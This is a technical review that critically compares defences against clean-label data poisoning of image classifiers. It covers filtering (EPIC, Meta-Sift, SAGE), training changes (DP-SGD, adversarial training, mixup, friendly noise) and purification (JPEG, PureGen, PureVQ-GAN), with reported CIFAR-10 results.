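Saha and colleagues tested the spectral signatures filter against their hidden-trigger attack. They ran it on the class they knew was poisoned and had it flag 135 of the 900 images, more than the 100 poisons present. The filter found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes and almost half for one pair. Flagging 135 images at random would have found about 15 poisons, so the filter usually did worse than random selection.

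Zeng and colleagues used similar scores to pick the 100 least suspicious images from a dog class in which 10% were poisons. A random choice would contain about 90 clean images. Selecting by spectral score gave 94 clean images under Narcissus and 87 under feature collision. Another score measured each image's distance from a typical image of the class, reconstructed from the poisoned network. Under Narcissus, all 100 images selected by this score were poisons. The Narcissus trigger is designed to resemble strong evidence for the class, so the reconstructed image probably contained the trigger.

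The older filters still offer some protection against correctly labelled poisons. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* tested them in full-length training runs on 100 sets of Witches' Brew poisons. Spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 10% and clean accuracy from 95% to 93%. Activation clustering cut them to 11% and 91%. The paper does not report how many poisons either filter removed, and some of the effect may come from losing data. If the defender correctly estimates 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, the published spectral rule removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 15% of the training set. In Peri and colleagues' experiments, removing a tenth of the images at random stopped a third of the Convex Polytope attacks.

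### Other traces of a trigger

Confusion Training, from 2023, flags as suspect the images that a network can still fit when the defender disrupts normal learning. As Han and colleagues describe it, the defender trains on the suspect data together with some clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt the link between a picture's content and its class, so the network fails to fit the clean images. It can still fit the poisons, because the trigger predicts their label whatever else is in the picture. The method needs a supply of clean images, and its signal should be weaker for single-image attacks, which give the network no common pattern to learn.

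Poisons from different attacks stand out at different depths of a network, so FLARE (2025) collects unusual activations from all the hidden layers rather than only the last. It selects the part of this information that best separates the data, splits the images into two groups and treats the more stable group as poisoned. It needs no verified images, but a wrong split can greatly reduce clean accuracy, which fell to about half in Han and colleagues' tests.

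### Dropping images with isolated gradients

EPIC, introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, filters during training and uses gradients instead of features. The paper starts from the observation that an attack may depend on only some of its poisons. It tests different combinations of poisons to find the smallest set that still makes the attack work. With Witches' Brew and from-scratch training, that set was about 8% of the poisons. With Bullseye Polytope and transfer learning, it was around 90%, because a target is easier to match when only the final layer's gradient matters.

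These effective poisons start from different base images, but their gradients end up close to the mislabelled target's. The paper argues that during this change, their gradients move away from those of their own class and from one another. The poisons are therefore isolated for part of training, and a filter that removes them then can stop the attack.

EPIC first trains normally for 10 to 30 passes over the data. Then, within each class, it chooses a set $S$ of representative images, called *medoids*, that solves

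$$\min_{S}\;\sum_{i}\,\min_{j\in S}\,\|g_i-g_j\|$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for image $i$ and the defender fixes the size of $S$. In other words, every image should have a medoid with a similar gradient. An exact solution would take too long, so EPIC adds medoids one at a time, and it uses only the gradient at the input to the last layer. It then assigns each image to its nearest medoid. A medoid with no images assigned to it except itself is isolated, and EPIC drops it. Training continues on the remaining images, and in a 200-pass run the procedure repeats every ten passes.

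The table shows the paper's main results on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The Witches' Brew test and the first Bullseye Polytope test used 100 sets of poisons, and the others used 20.

| Attack | Training | Attack success, without → with EPIC | Clean accuracy, without → with EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | From scratch | 45 → 1 | 95.0 → 90.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 79 → 12 | 94.4 → 88.3 |
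| Bullseye Polytope | Final layer only | 86 → 1 | 94.7 → 94.8 |
| Feature collision | Final layer only | 40 → 0 | 94.7 → 94.8 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80 → 0 | 92.2 → 92.4 |

The defence barely reduces accuracy in transfer learning but lowers it by several points in from-scratch training. The loss depends on how many medoids the defender chooses. When the number of medoids equalled 10% of the data, Witches' Brew succeeded 2.3% of the time and the model's accuracy was 92.5%. At 30%, the attack's success rate fell to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. The defence added 10 to 30 minutes to a training time of 78 minutes.

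The paper also proves that training with EPIC lowers the loss similarly to training on all the data, provided that dropping images changes the overall gradient only slightly. The proof concerns accuracy and does not guarantee that the filter will catch the poisons.

EPIC's main weakness is that rare but legitimate images can also have isolated gradients. In the test described earlier, it dropped 40% of CIFAR-10 but only about 60 of the 500 poisons. If 8% of the poisons are effective, only about 40 mattered, and the 60 that EPIC dropped could have included all of them. Han and colleagues did not check which poisons EPIC removed, so the attack may have failed either because the effective poisons were gone or because the network trained on much less data.

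### Selecting a clean subset

Meta-Sift is designed only to find a small group of images that are all clean. Many other defences need such a group as a reference. Zeng and colleagues show that one detector found 99.95% of BadNets poisons when it had 100 clean reference images, but only 3% when one of those 100 was a poison.

A defender might ask people to check the reference images, but the 48 annotators in Zeng and colleagues' study missed over 86% of the poisons from the five clean-label attacks. Across the whole study, they also mistakenly flagged about 9% of clean images. If that rate applied to the clean-label sets, removing the flagged images would have reduced the share of poisons from 10% to about 9.5%. The result mainly applies to attacks that use triggers, because three of the five were versions of Narcissus and the other two were the label-consistent and hidden-trigger attacks.

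Meta-Sift starts from the idea that a network trained only on clean images should do badly on poisons. It looks for a way to split the data so that a network trained on one part, $B$, has the highest possible loss on the rest:

$$\max_{B}\;\sum_{i\notin B}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_B)\quad\text{where }\theta_B\text{ is the }\theta\text{ that minimises}\quad\sum_{i\in B}\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta)$$

$B$ must contain at least half the data and the same number of images from each class. If most images in every class are clean, the best split should put the clean images in $B$ and the poisoned images outside it.

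Trying every split of the data is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. A small additional network learns to set the weight from the image's loss while the main network trains. This process takes two passes over the data. Meta-Sift repeats it five times, applies random crops, rotations, flips and blurring before scoring the images, and averages the weights. The images with the highest weights in each class form the clean subset.

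Zeng and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, three of them clean-label. They selected 1,000 images under each attack, and none was poisoned. The results were the same on traffic signs, faces and small subsets of ImageNet. The clean-label attacks poisoned 10% of one class. Zeng and colleagues also tried 1%, but that test is less informative because 100 images chosen at random from a class with 1% poisons would include no poison more than a third of the time.

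Meta-Sift's premise is weaker when poisoned images are correctly labelled, because a network trained on clean images may still classify a poisoned dog as a dog. On traffic signs, Meta-Sift could separate BadNets poisons from clean images almost perfectly, but under Narcissus its selection of clean images stayed accurate only up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this is enough for a reference set but too few to train a good model. Meta-Sift also stops working when half of a class is poisoned.

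They tried to defeat their own method by perturbing the poisons further to give them a low loss or high weights. The method still selected no poisons. But the extra perturbations cut Narcissus's success rate from 100% to between 6% and 10%, so this did not test the method against an effective clean-label attack.

Meta-Sift succeeds at finding clean images, but the images with the lowest weights are not necessarily poisoned. When Han and colleagues used it to remove the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, they caught at most about a fifth of the poisons.

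### Voting with known poisons

SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in 2026, needs examples of both clean and poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, the defender supplies 20 verified clean images, two from each class, and two verified poisons, all from the suspect training set.

Such a small set is not enough to train a poison detector, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on CIFAR-100 instead. The training task is to predict an image's class from its similarity to other images with known labels. At defence time, the extractor stays fixed, and the verified images vote on whether each remaining image $i$ is a poison:

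$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G}\exp\big(\tau\,\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)\big)}$$

$G$ is the set of verified images, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. $\text{sim}(z_i,z_j)$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and τ controls how much more the closest images count. The result lies between 0 and 1, and SAGE removes image $i$ if it is at least 0.5.

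Because clean voters outnumber poisoned ones ten to one, SAGE removes an image only if it is clearly more similar to the poisons. Suppose an image is equally similar to both poisons and equally similar to all 20 clean images. SAGE removes it only if $\exp(\tau d)\ge 10$, where $d$ is its similarity to the poisons minus its similarity to the clean images. This requires $d$ to be at least 0.18 when τ is 13, and at least 0.65 when τ is 3.5. Han and colleagues report both values of τ for what appear to be the same settings, so it is unclear how strict the vote was in their experiments.

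SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every single-image test on CIFAR-10. Its results depended heavily on which known clean images it was given. With two from each class, it wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images, although the main results imply 350 to 500. With known clean images chosen at random, it wrongly removed 1,500 to 2,200 and needed about five known poisons to find most of the others. A random choice can leave out a class, and images from that class may then resemble the known poisons more than any of the known clean images.

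Knowing two poisons is a strong assumption. If 1% of the training set is poisoned, a defender must examine about 200 random images to come across two poisons, and must then recognise them. Annotators who catch 14% of poisons would need to look at roughly 1,400 images to identify two, and at the error rate in Zeng and colleagues' study they would also flag about 130 clean images. Han and colleagues therefore assume a forensic expert, but do not specify how the expert would confirm that a correctly labelled image with no visible fault is a poison.

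A defender with two confirmed poisons also knows, before running SAGE, that an attack has taken place, which class the attacker altered, and how the feature extractor represents the poisons. The other filters have to work without this information. The assumption that the defender has two confirmed poisons is most realistic after an incident, when investigators have traced some of the altered images, and least realistic for routine checks of newly collected data.

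Even then, the known poisons must resemble the unknown ones. If two attackers had poisoned the same dataset, examples from one attack might not help find the other. Han and colleagues also did not test what happens when the verified clean set contains a poison. With only two clean images per class, one poison would supply half of a class's clean votes.

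## Defences that change how the model is trained

A defender who cannot tell which images are poisoned can keep them all and change the training procedure. A poison's perturbation is small and designed to change the weights in a particular way. If training weakens that effect, the network can still learn what dogs and frogs look like. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, describes the aim as making features robust enough that tiny perturbations cannot control the classifier.

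Another survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), concludes that most training-time defences are largely ineffective against clean-label attacks. However, it includes filters in that category and supports the conclusion with papers from 2021 and 2022. Tests of the methods that keep all the data are more encouraging, although these methods often reduce accuracy.

### Clipping gradients and adding noise

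DP-SGD, or differentially private stochastic gradient descent, is a training method originally meant to stop models from leaking information about individual training records. At each step, it computes the gradient $g_i$ of every image in a batch of $B$ images and updates the weights like this:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\left(\frac{\bar g_1+\dots+\bar g_B}{B}+z\right)$$

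The left-hand formula *clips* each gradient to a maximum length $C$. If $C$ is 1, a gradient of length 7 shrinks to 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. $z$ is random noise drawn anew at each step, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, proposed DP-SGD as a general defence against poisoning. They had found that the gradients of poisons tend to be longer than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. In one example using shopping records, the poison's gradient was on average 7.5 times as long as a clean one, and the attack succeeded. With DP-SGD, the ratio fell to 1.1 and the attack failed.

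The main tests used feature collision, with no fixed perturbation bound, against models that the victim retrained on the poisoned data. With one poison at a time, the attack succeeded on 50% of targets for a small CIFAR-10 network. Clipping alone reduced this to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. One setting that also added noise gave the same protection with a 15% loss. These success rates are not comparable with the usual ones because the tests counted a target as a success if any one of up to 100 candidate poisons worked at any point during retraining.

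Clipping was much less effective against several poisons at once, a case the researchers tested only on the shopping records. The attack still succeeded over 94% of the time, although it needed about five poisons instead of one. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but several can still add up. Noise makes it harder for them to push the model consistently in one direction, but enough noise to reduce the success rate to 7% also cut the model's accuracy by three quarters. This may help explain why researchers disagree about which part of DP-SGD matters. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* attributes the protection to noise, while *Amulet* (2025), a software library for testing how defences interact, cites an analysis that attributes it to clipping alone.

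Witches' Brew uses hundreds of poisons, so noise should matter more. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested DP-SGD against it on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and a perturbation limit of ε = 16. The attack succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 77% with a little noise and 1% with five times as much. Clean accuracy fell from 92.1% without a defence to 91.3% at the lower noise level and 81.6% at the higher one.

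#### Why an almost empty guarantee can still go with a working defence

DP-SGD comes with a mathematical guarantee that one training record can change the outcome only so much. If the datasets $D$ and $D'$ differ in one image, then for any outcome, such as the network labelling the target a dog,

$$\Pr[\text{outcome with }D']\;\le\;e^{\epsilon_{\text{p}}}\,\Pr[\text{outcome with }D]+\delta$$

The *privacy budget* $\epsilon_{\text{p}}$ has nothing to do with the perturbation bound. More noise makes it and δ smaller and the guarantee stronger.

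In their 2024 paper on diffusion denoising, Hong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with $\epsilon_{\text{p}}=1$ and $\delta=0.05$. If a network trained on clean data would never give the target the attacker's label, applying the formula repeatedly limits the probability of that label to 5% with one altered image, 19% with two, 56% with three and 100% with four. The attacker altered 500, so the guarantee put no limit on the attack's success. Even so, Witches' Brew succeeded only 4% of the time, compared with 65% without a defence. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 76%.

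DP-SGD's privacy guarantee has to cover the most harmful change anyone could make to an image, including changes that no known attack can find. Existing poisons rely on large gradients or on many gradients that point the same way, and DP-SGD disrupts both. The 2020 tests that used clipping without noise had no privacy guarantee. The protection has therefore been shown only in experiments against known attacks, and a better attack could defeat it.

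Implementation details also matter. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* clipped the combined gradient of each batch instead of each image's gradient, so a poison could still dominate its batch. Against this version, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials, even with enough noise to cut accuracy from 92% to 70%. In the 2024 test, which used a standard privacy library, the same attack succeeded in only 7% of trials and accuracy was 94%. The clipping method may explain part of the difference.

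### Training against the defender's own attacks

Adversarial training was designed for *adversarial examples*, images that an attacker alters at test time to fool a finished model. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\Delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,\,y_i;\,\theta)$$

In adversarial training, the inner step looks for the change to each image that raises its loss the most. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. A network trained this way relies less on faint patterns, which also makes it harder to poison.

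Adversarial training greatly reduces clean accuracy and makes training much slower. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* tested it against Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, with a 1% poisoning budget, an ε of 16 and a victim who retrained only the final layer. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92% to 78% when the defender trained with a bound of 8, and to 59% with a bound of 16. Training took 42 minutes instead of 8. A smaller bound may not be enough, since Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that the attack still succeeded 96% of the time when the defender used a bound of 4.

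The main proposal in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* is a version aimed at poisoning. Instead of making adversarial examples, the defender makes poisons. The defender doesn't know the real target, so ordinary training images stand in for it. For each batch, the procedure is to

1. split the images at random into stand-in poisons (about 75% in the main tests) and stand-in targets;
2. choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label among the poisons;
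3. run a known attack for a few steps, altering the poisons so that they push the current network towards that wrong label;
4. train the network on the altered poisons and the unaltered targets, all with their true labels.

Step 3 is the inner step, and step 4 is the outer one. With gradient matching as the known attack, $x_p$ for the stand-in poisons and $x_t$ for the stand-in targets, they are roughly

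$$\Delta^*\approx\arg\min_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathcal B(\Delta,\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[\ell(x_p+\Delta^*,y_p;\theta)+\ell(x_t,y_t;\theta)\big]$$

$\mathcal B$ is the gradient-matching objective of Witches' Brew, and $y_p$ and $y_t$ are true labels. A real attacker takes about 250 steps to make the poisons, but the defender uses five. The defender needs fewer because its poisons have to work only on the current network, which it can access directly.

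The table shows the original results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The attacks used an ε of 16 and a budget of 1%, except that MetaPoison used an ε of 8 plus its recolouring, and the hidden-trigger attack used a budget of 5%. Where possible, the attackers knew about the defence and trained their surrogates with it.

| Attack | Victim trains | Attack success, without → with defence (%) | Clean accuracy, without → with defence (%) | Training time |
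|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witches' Brew | From scratch | 90 → 0 | 92.0 → 88.3 | 16 min → 4 h 14 min |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 70 → 10 | 86.1 → 81.3 | 28 min → 2 h 7 min |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80 → 0 | 91.9 → 88.5 | 17 min → 1 h |
| Bullseye Polytope | Final layer | 100 → 10 | 92.0 → 88.6 | 8 min → 40 min |
| Hidden trigger | Final layer | 56 → 25 | 86.1 → 86.4 | Not reported |

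Most of these results come from 20 trials, so an observed attack success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The protection also depends heavily on the share of each training batch that the defence turns into poisons. In the final-layer test, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 90% of the time when that share was 25%, and 70% of the time when it was 50%.

In the defended network, poisons no longer cluster tightly around the target. If a poison does land near the target, the network classifies it as the target's true class, as if the poison were mislabelled. Some of this protection comes from the pretrained network alone. When the defender trained the base network this way and someone else retrained the final layer normally on poisoned data, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. The 2020 gradient-shaping study found something similar for models pretrained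 with DP-SGD. Publishers of pretrained networks could therefore give their users some protection.

In the original tests, training against gradient matching alone kept the success rates of MetaPoison, feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and the hidden-trigger attack at 10% or below. Hong and colleagues warn that a network trained against one attack may remain vulnerable to others, but these results suggest that the protection extends to other attacks that make faint changes to whole images.

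But the warning applies to visible patches. In a separate test, the attacker put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on 5% of the training images. Training with random noise patches cut the success rate of a noise-like trigger from 70% to 30%, but that of a small Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Using pieces of other training images as patches, which is the same as CutMix, worked better. It cut both rates to about 26% with no noticeable drop in accuracy or increase in time.

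### Mixing images together

When CutMix pastes a piece of one image onto another, it also mixes their labels in proportion to the area. *Mixup* blends whole images:

$$\hat x=\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2,\qquad \hat y=\lambda y_1+(1-\lambda)y_2$$

If λ is 0.5 and $x_1$ is a poisoned dog image with a perturbation of 16 steps, mixup halves the perturbation to 8 steps and overlays a half-transparent second image. The mixed image is labelled half dog and half the second image's class. Mixing four images equally reduces the perturbation to 4 steps. Mixup also encourages predictions to change gradually between training images, which Borgnia and colleagues argue makes it harder for poisons to create a small region around the target in which the network gives the wrong label.

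They tested several kinds of augmentation against Witches' Brew, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a 1% budget and an ε of 16. *Cutout* blacks out part of each image. *MaxUp* makes several altered copies of each image (here, four with cutout) and trains on the copy with the highest loss. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Attack success | Attack success when the surrogate uses the same augmentation | Clean accuracy |
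|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crops and flips | 90 | 90 | 92.1 |
| Mixup, two images | 45 | 72 | 91.5 |
| Mixup, four images | 5 | 55 | 87.5 |
| CutMix | 75 | 60 | 91.6 |
| Cutout | 60 | 81 | 91.6 |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5 | 20 | 86.1 |

The claim in the paper's title, protection "without an accuracy tradeoff", holds only for the methods that let through at least 45% of attacks. The two that nearly stopped the basic attack lowered accuracy by about five or six percentage points. The paper reports each rate as an average over 20 runs, but some unrounded rates, such as 81.25%, are impossible with 20 runs that each succeed or fail. Small differences between the rows should not count for much.

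CutMix defends against patches better than mixup does. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up study, tested a small patch placed on a tenth of the images in one CIFAR-10 class. The trigger worked 46% of the time with ordinary training, 24% with mixup and 7% with CutMix, and accuracy stayed at 94% to 95%. When every image in the class carried the patch, mixup did not help, while CutMix cut the success rate from 98% to 14% and raised clean accuracy from 85% to 94%. CutMix often takes a piece of the image that doesn't include the patch, so the network has to learn the real features of the class. Mixup makes the patch fainter but does not remove it.

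The follow-up also tested older attacks, with 20 trials each. Mixup and CutMix both reduced feature collision's success rate from 80% to 5%. They reduced Convex Polytope's less, from 95% to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. CutMix lowered the label-consistent backdoor's success rate from 65% to 15% and the hidden-trigger backdoor's from 60% to 10%. On ImageNet, two-image mixup reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew from 90% to 50% and four-image mixup reduced it to 30%, but each condition had only ten trials.

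Borgnia and colleagues also prove that mixing $k$ images by averaging them before adding random noise makes the differential privacy guarantee at least $k$ times stronger than adding the same noise to single images. This is because each image contributes only $1/k$ of the average.

### Friendly noise

Random noise strong enough to disrupt a poison can also hide details that the network needs. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, therefore look for the largest change to each training image that the network barely reacts to. With $n_i$ for the change to image $x_i$, they solve

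$$n_i=\arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\zeta}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+n)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|n\|_2$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the network's probabilities for each class. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much those probabilities change, and is zero if they stay the same. The second term rewards larger noise, λ sets that term's weight, and ζ limits the change to each colour value.

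The method depends on poisons being fragile. An attacker has to find an unusual point close to the original image, where the loss rises sharply, to give a dog picture the gradient of a mislabelled frog within a tight bound. Moving the poison slightly away from that point changes its gradient, so it no longer matches the frog's.

The defender first trains the network for five passes over the data, so that it forms rough class boundaries, and then computes the friendly noise once for each image. This noise is mostly in areas where the network tolerates large changes. A poison's perturbation may lie elsewhere, so the defender also adds fresh random noise to every image throughout training. With each kind of noise limited to 16 steps, as in the main tests, the total can reach 32, twice the attacker's limit.

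The combination reduced the success rate of Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 0% over 20 sets of poisons, with a 1% budget and an ε of 16. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. With an ε of 8, the success rate fell from 50% to 0%, with the same loss of clean accuracy. Training took 37 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for the poisoning version of adversarial training.

The friendly part may not be necessary. When Liu and colleagues used only random noise, drawn uniformly from a range of 32 steps either way, the attack again never succeeded, and accuracy was 91.6%, as good as with the full method. Other kinds of random noise reduced accuracy by about two points more. With friendly noise alone, 10% of attacks succeeded.

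The defence worked less well against other attacks. Sleeper Agent's success rate, with an ε of 16, fell from 83% to 22%, while accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 89.8%. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 45% to 20%, but the noise may not account for the whole drop, because only the defended model used ordinary augmentation. When the victim retrained only the final layer, the success rate fell from 100% to 35% for Bullseye Polytope and from 100% to 30% for feature collision, and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

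Witches' Brew copes with random cropping by averaging over a sample of crops, and the same approach could work for random noise. Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot plan for the noise because there are too many possible patterns, but the attacker does not need to consider them all. When Liu and colleagues tried averaging over noise patterns with Sleeper Agent, the success rate against the defence rose from 22% to 31%, a difference within the margin of error.

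*HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) adds noise only to the training images with the most influence on the model. It estimates how each image, and each pixel in it, affects the loss on a separate validation set, then changes the pixels in the direction that should lower that loss. This leaves most images unchanged, but the selection may miss the poisons of a single-image attack, which are designed to have little effect on ordinary images. The estimates can also be inaccurate for deep networks, although *HINT* uses them mainly to rank images, which requires less precision.

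Newer tests in *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) confirm that friendly noise works against Witches' Brew, reducing its success rate from 44% to 0% with 91% clean accuracy. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 46% to 8% when the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network, a better result than in the original final-layer test. Narcissus's average success rate fell from 44% to 8%, but with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so the trigger must still have worked well in some runs.

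## Defences that clean every training image

In purification, the defender passes every training image through a transformation that removes very fine detail but keeps what the picture shows, then trains on the results as usual. A poison's perturbation usually consists of such detail, so the defender does not need to discard any images or find the poisons, which filters and human inspectors often miss. But clean images lose detail too, so the network may become less accurate on ordinary photographs.

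Purification can also build on a filter. *Mendata* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2023) keeps the images that a filter labels clean and repairs the others instead of discarding them. It alters each suspect image slightly until the features of the suspect group are distributed like those of the clean group. The clean group may contain a few poisons but must be mostly clean. The methods below avoid this requirement by treating every image alike.

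### JPEG compression

The simplest purifier is ordinary JPEG compression. JPEG separates brightness from colour, divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from a flat tone to rapid alternation between pixels. Each pattern has a coefficient $c$, the amount of that pattern in the block, which JPEG rounds to a multiple of a step size $q$:

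$$\hat c=q\cdot\text{round}(c/q)$$

*Shield* (2018) proposed JPEG compression as a defence against images altered at test time. According to the paper, JPEG's rounding suppresses fine patterns most because people notice them least. Lower quality settings use larger rounding steps.

Suppose $q$ is 40 and a poison's perturbation raises a coefficient from 5 to 13. Both values round to 0, so the perturbation disappears. If it raises the coefficient from 15 to 23, the rounded value changes from 0 to 40, so the perturbation grows but is no longer the one the attacker calculated. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) observed this effect in poisons made for image generators. The changes to the pixel values clustered around two values before compression, but after compression at quality 25 they followed a single bell-shaped curve, much like random error.

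Early work on test-time attacks showed the limits of JPEG compression. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often reversed most of the damage from small perturbations but not from larger ones. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) adds that strong compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place.

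### PureGen

JPEG applies the same rounding rules to any picture. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, instead use models that have learned what photographs look like. Their first version uses an *energy-based model*, a network $G$ that gives each image a single number, its energy. The energy is low for natural-looking images and tends to be higher for poisoned ones. The purifier repeatedly updates the image $x$:

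$$x_{\tau+\Delta\tau}=x_\tau-\Delta\tau\,\nabla_x G(x_\tau)+\sqrt{2\Delta\tau}\;\xi_\tau$$

The middle term changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the energy. The last term adds fresh random noise $\xi_\tau$, and $\Delta\tau$ sets the step size. This procedure is called *Langevin dynamics*.

If the purifier ran for unlimited steps, it would produce a random image from the model's distribution, with no trace of the poison or the original picture, so it has to stop early. If an attacker adds faint dog-like features to a picture of a horse, the picture is still much closer to other horses than to dogs, so the first steps replace the dog-like detail with horse-like detail.

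Bhat and colleagues used 150 steps when the victim trained from scratch. After about that many steps, the purified poison became closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. A real defender cannot measure this without the clean original, and the best number of steps depends on the attacker's perturbation bound.

The second version uses a diffusion model. It first adds noise in small steps,

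$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\xi_t$$

where $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise in step $t$. A network then removes the noise one step at a time. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the network fills in plausible detail based on the shapes that remain visible. Hong and colleagues use the same idea to obtain a mathematical guarantee.

A diffusion model for generating images normally learns to reverse 1,000 steps of added noise, which leave nothing of the original image. Bhat and colleagues used only 75 steps to clean images for classifiers trained from scratch, so they trained their diffusion model on only the first 250. This model generates poor pictures but purifies better. In one test with 125 cleaning steps, the classifier's accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 88.0% for a model trained on all 1,000. The attack's success rate fell from 6.4% to 4.4%, but this difference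 is small compared with the variation between classes.

### PureVQ-GAN

Branch and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PureGen, replace the repeated steps with a single pass through a network. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The purifier replaces each vector $z$ with the nearest entry in a learned *codebook* of 512 vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{512}$:

$$e_q=\arg\min_{e_k}\|z-e_k\|_2$$

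A decoder then rebuilds the image from the replacements. If a perturbation moves $z$ only slightly, the nearest codebook vector usually stays the same. When this holds at all 64 positions, the decoder produces the same picture for the poisoned image as for the clean one.

Choosing one of 512 vectors takes 9 bits, so the code for a whole image takes 576 bits, or 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the original. The codebook therefore has to represent common shapes and textures and has little room for an unusual faint pattern. However, the encoder may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in $z$, so the small code size does not prove that the defence is safe.

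During training, a second network learns to distinguish rebuilt images from real ones, which helps the decoder produce sharp images. Without this network, the defence stopped attacks just as well, but the images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate. A codebook of only 64 vectors also reduced attack success to nearly zero. The protection seems to come mainly from coarse rounding, as it does with JPEG.

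Branch and colleagues report an image quality score above 40 decibels, which is hard to reconcile with a code of only 72 bytes. That score corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.5 steps per colour value. An output that close to a poisoned input would also keep much of a perturbation of 8 steps.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows attack success followed by clean accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-18. The first two attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, and the victim trained the network from scratch. For Bullseye Polytope, the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across ten Narcissus triggers, one for each class.

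| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 94.8 | 44.0 (33.6) / 94.9 | 46 / 89.8 |
| EPIC | 10 / 85.1 | 27.3 (34.0) / 82.2 | 42 / 82.0 |
| Friendly noise | 0 / 91.2 | 8.3 (22.3) / 91.0 | 8 / 87.8 |
| JPEG, best setting for each attack | 0 / 90.0 | 1.8 (1.2) / 92.9 | 0 / 90.4 |
| JPEG, quality 50 throughout | 0 / 91.7 | 1.7 (1.0) / 91.8 | 0 / 90.4 |
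| PureGen, energy-based | 1 / 93.0 | 1.4 (0.8) / 92.9 | 0 / 87.5 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0 / 90.9 | 1.6 (0.8) / 91.0 | 0 / 91.5 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0 / 92.8 | 1.6 (0.9) / 94.6 | 0 / 91.4 |

Without a defence, Narcissus's success depended heavily on the class, which is why its standard deviation is large. The strongest trigger worked on 94% of test images. With JPEG at quality 75 or either version of PureGen, no trigger worked on more than about 4%. Even without an attack, a classifier with 92% accuracy would misclassify roughly 1% of images from other classes into any given class, so these defences left little of the trigger's effect.

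There were 100 trials for gradient matching and 50 for Bullseye Polytope, so an attack that scored zero could still have a true success rate of up to about 3% or 6% respectively.

Only the PureVQ-GAN row is new in the 2025 paper by Branch and colleagues. The other rows match PureGen's to the last digit, including the standard deviations, so Branch and colleagues almost certainly copied them. The figures for EPIC and friendly noise therefore date from 2024 and are not a second test. The paper also cites the wrong sources for these two defences, one a paper on speeding up language models and the other a paper on membership exposure, a privacy problem.

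For the published JPEG row, Bhat and colleagues chose quality 25 for gradient matching, 75 for Narcissus and 50 for Bullseye Polytope after seeing the results. A defender who did not know the attack could not choose the setting this way. However, the paper's appendix shows that quality 50 works almost equally well against all three, so JPEG's good performance does not depend on the selection.

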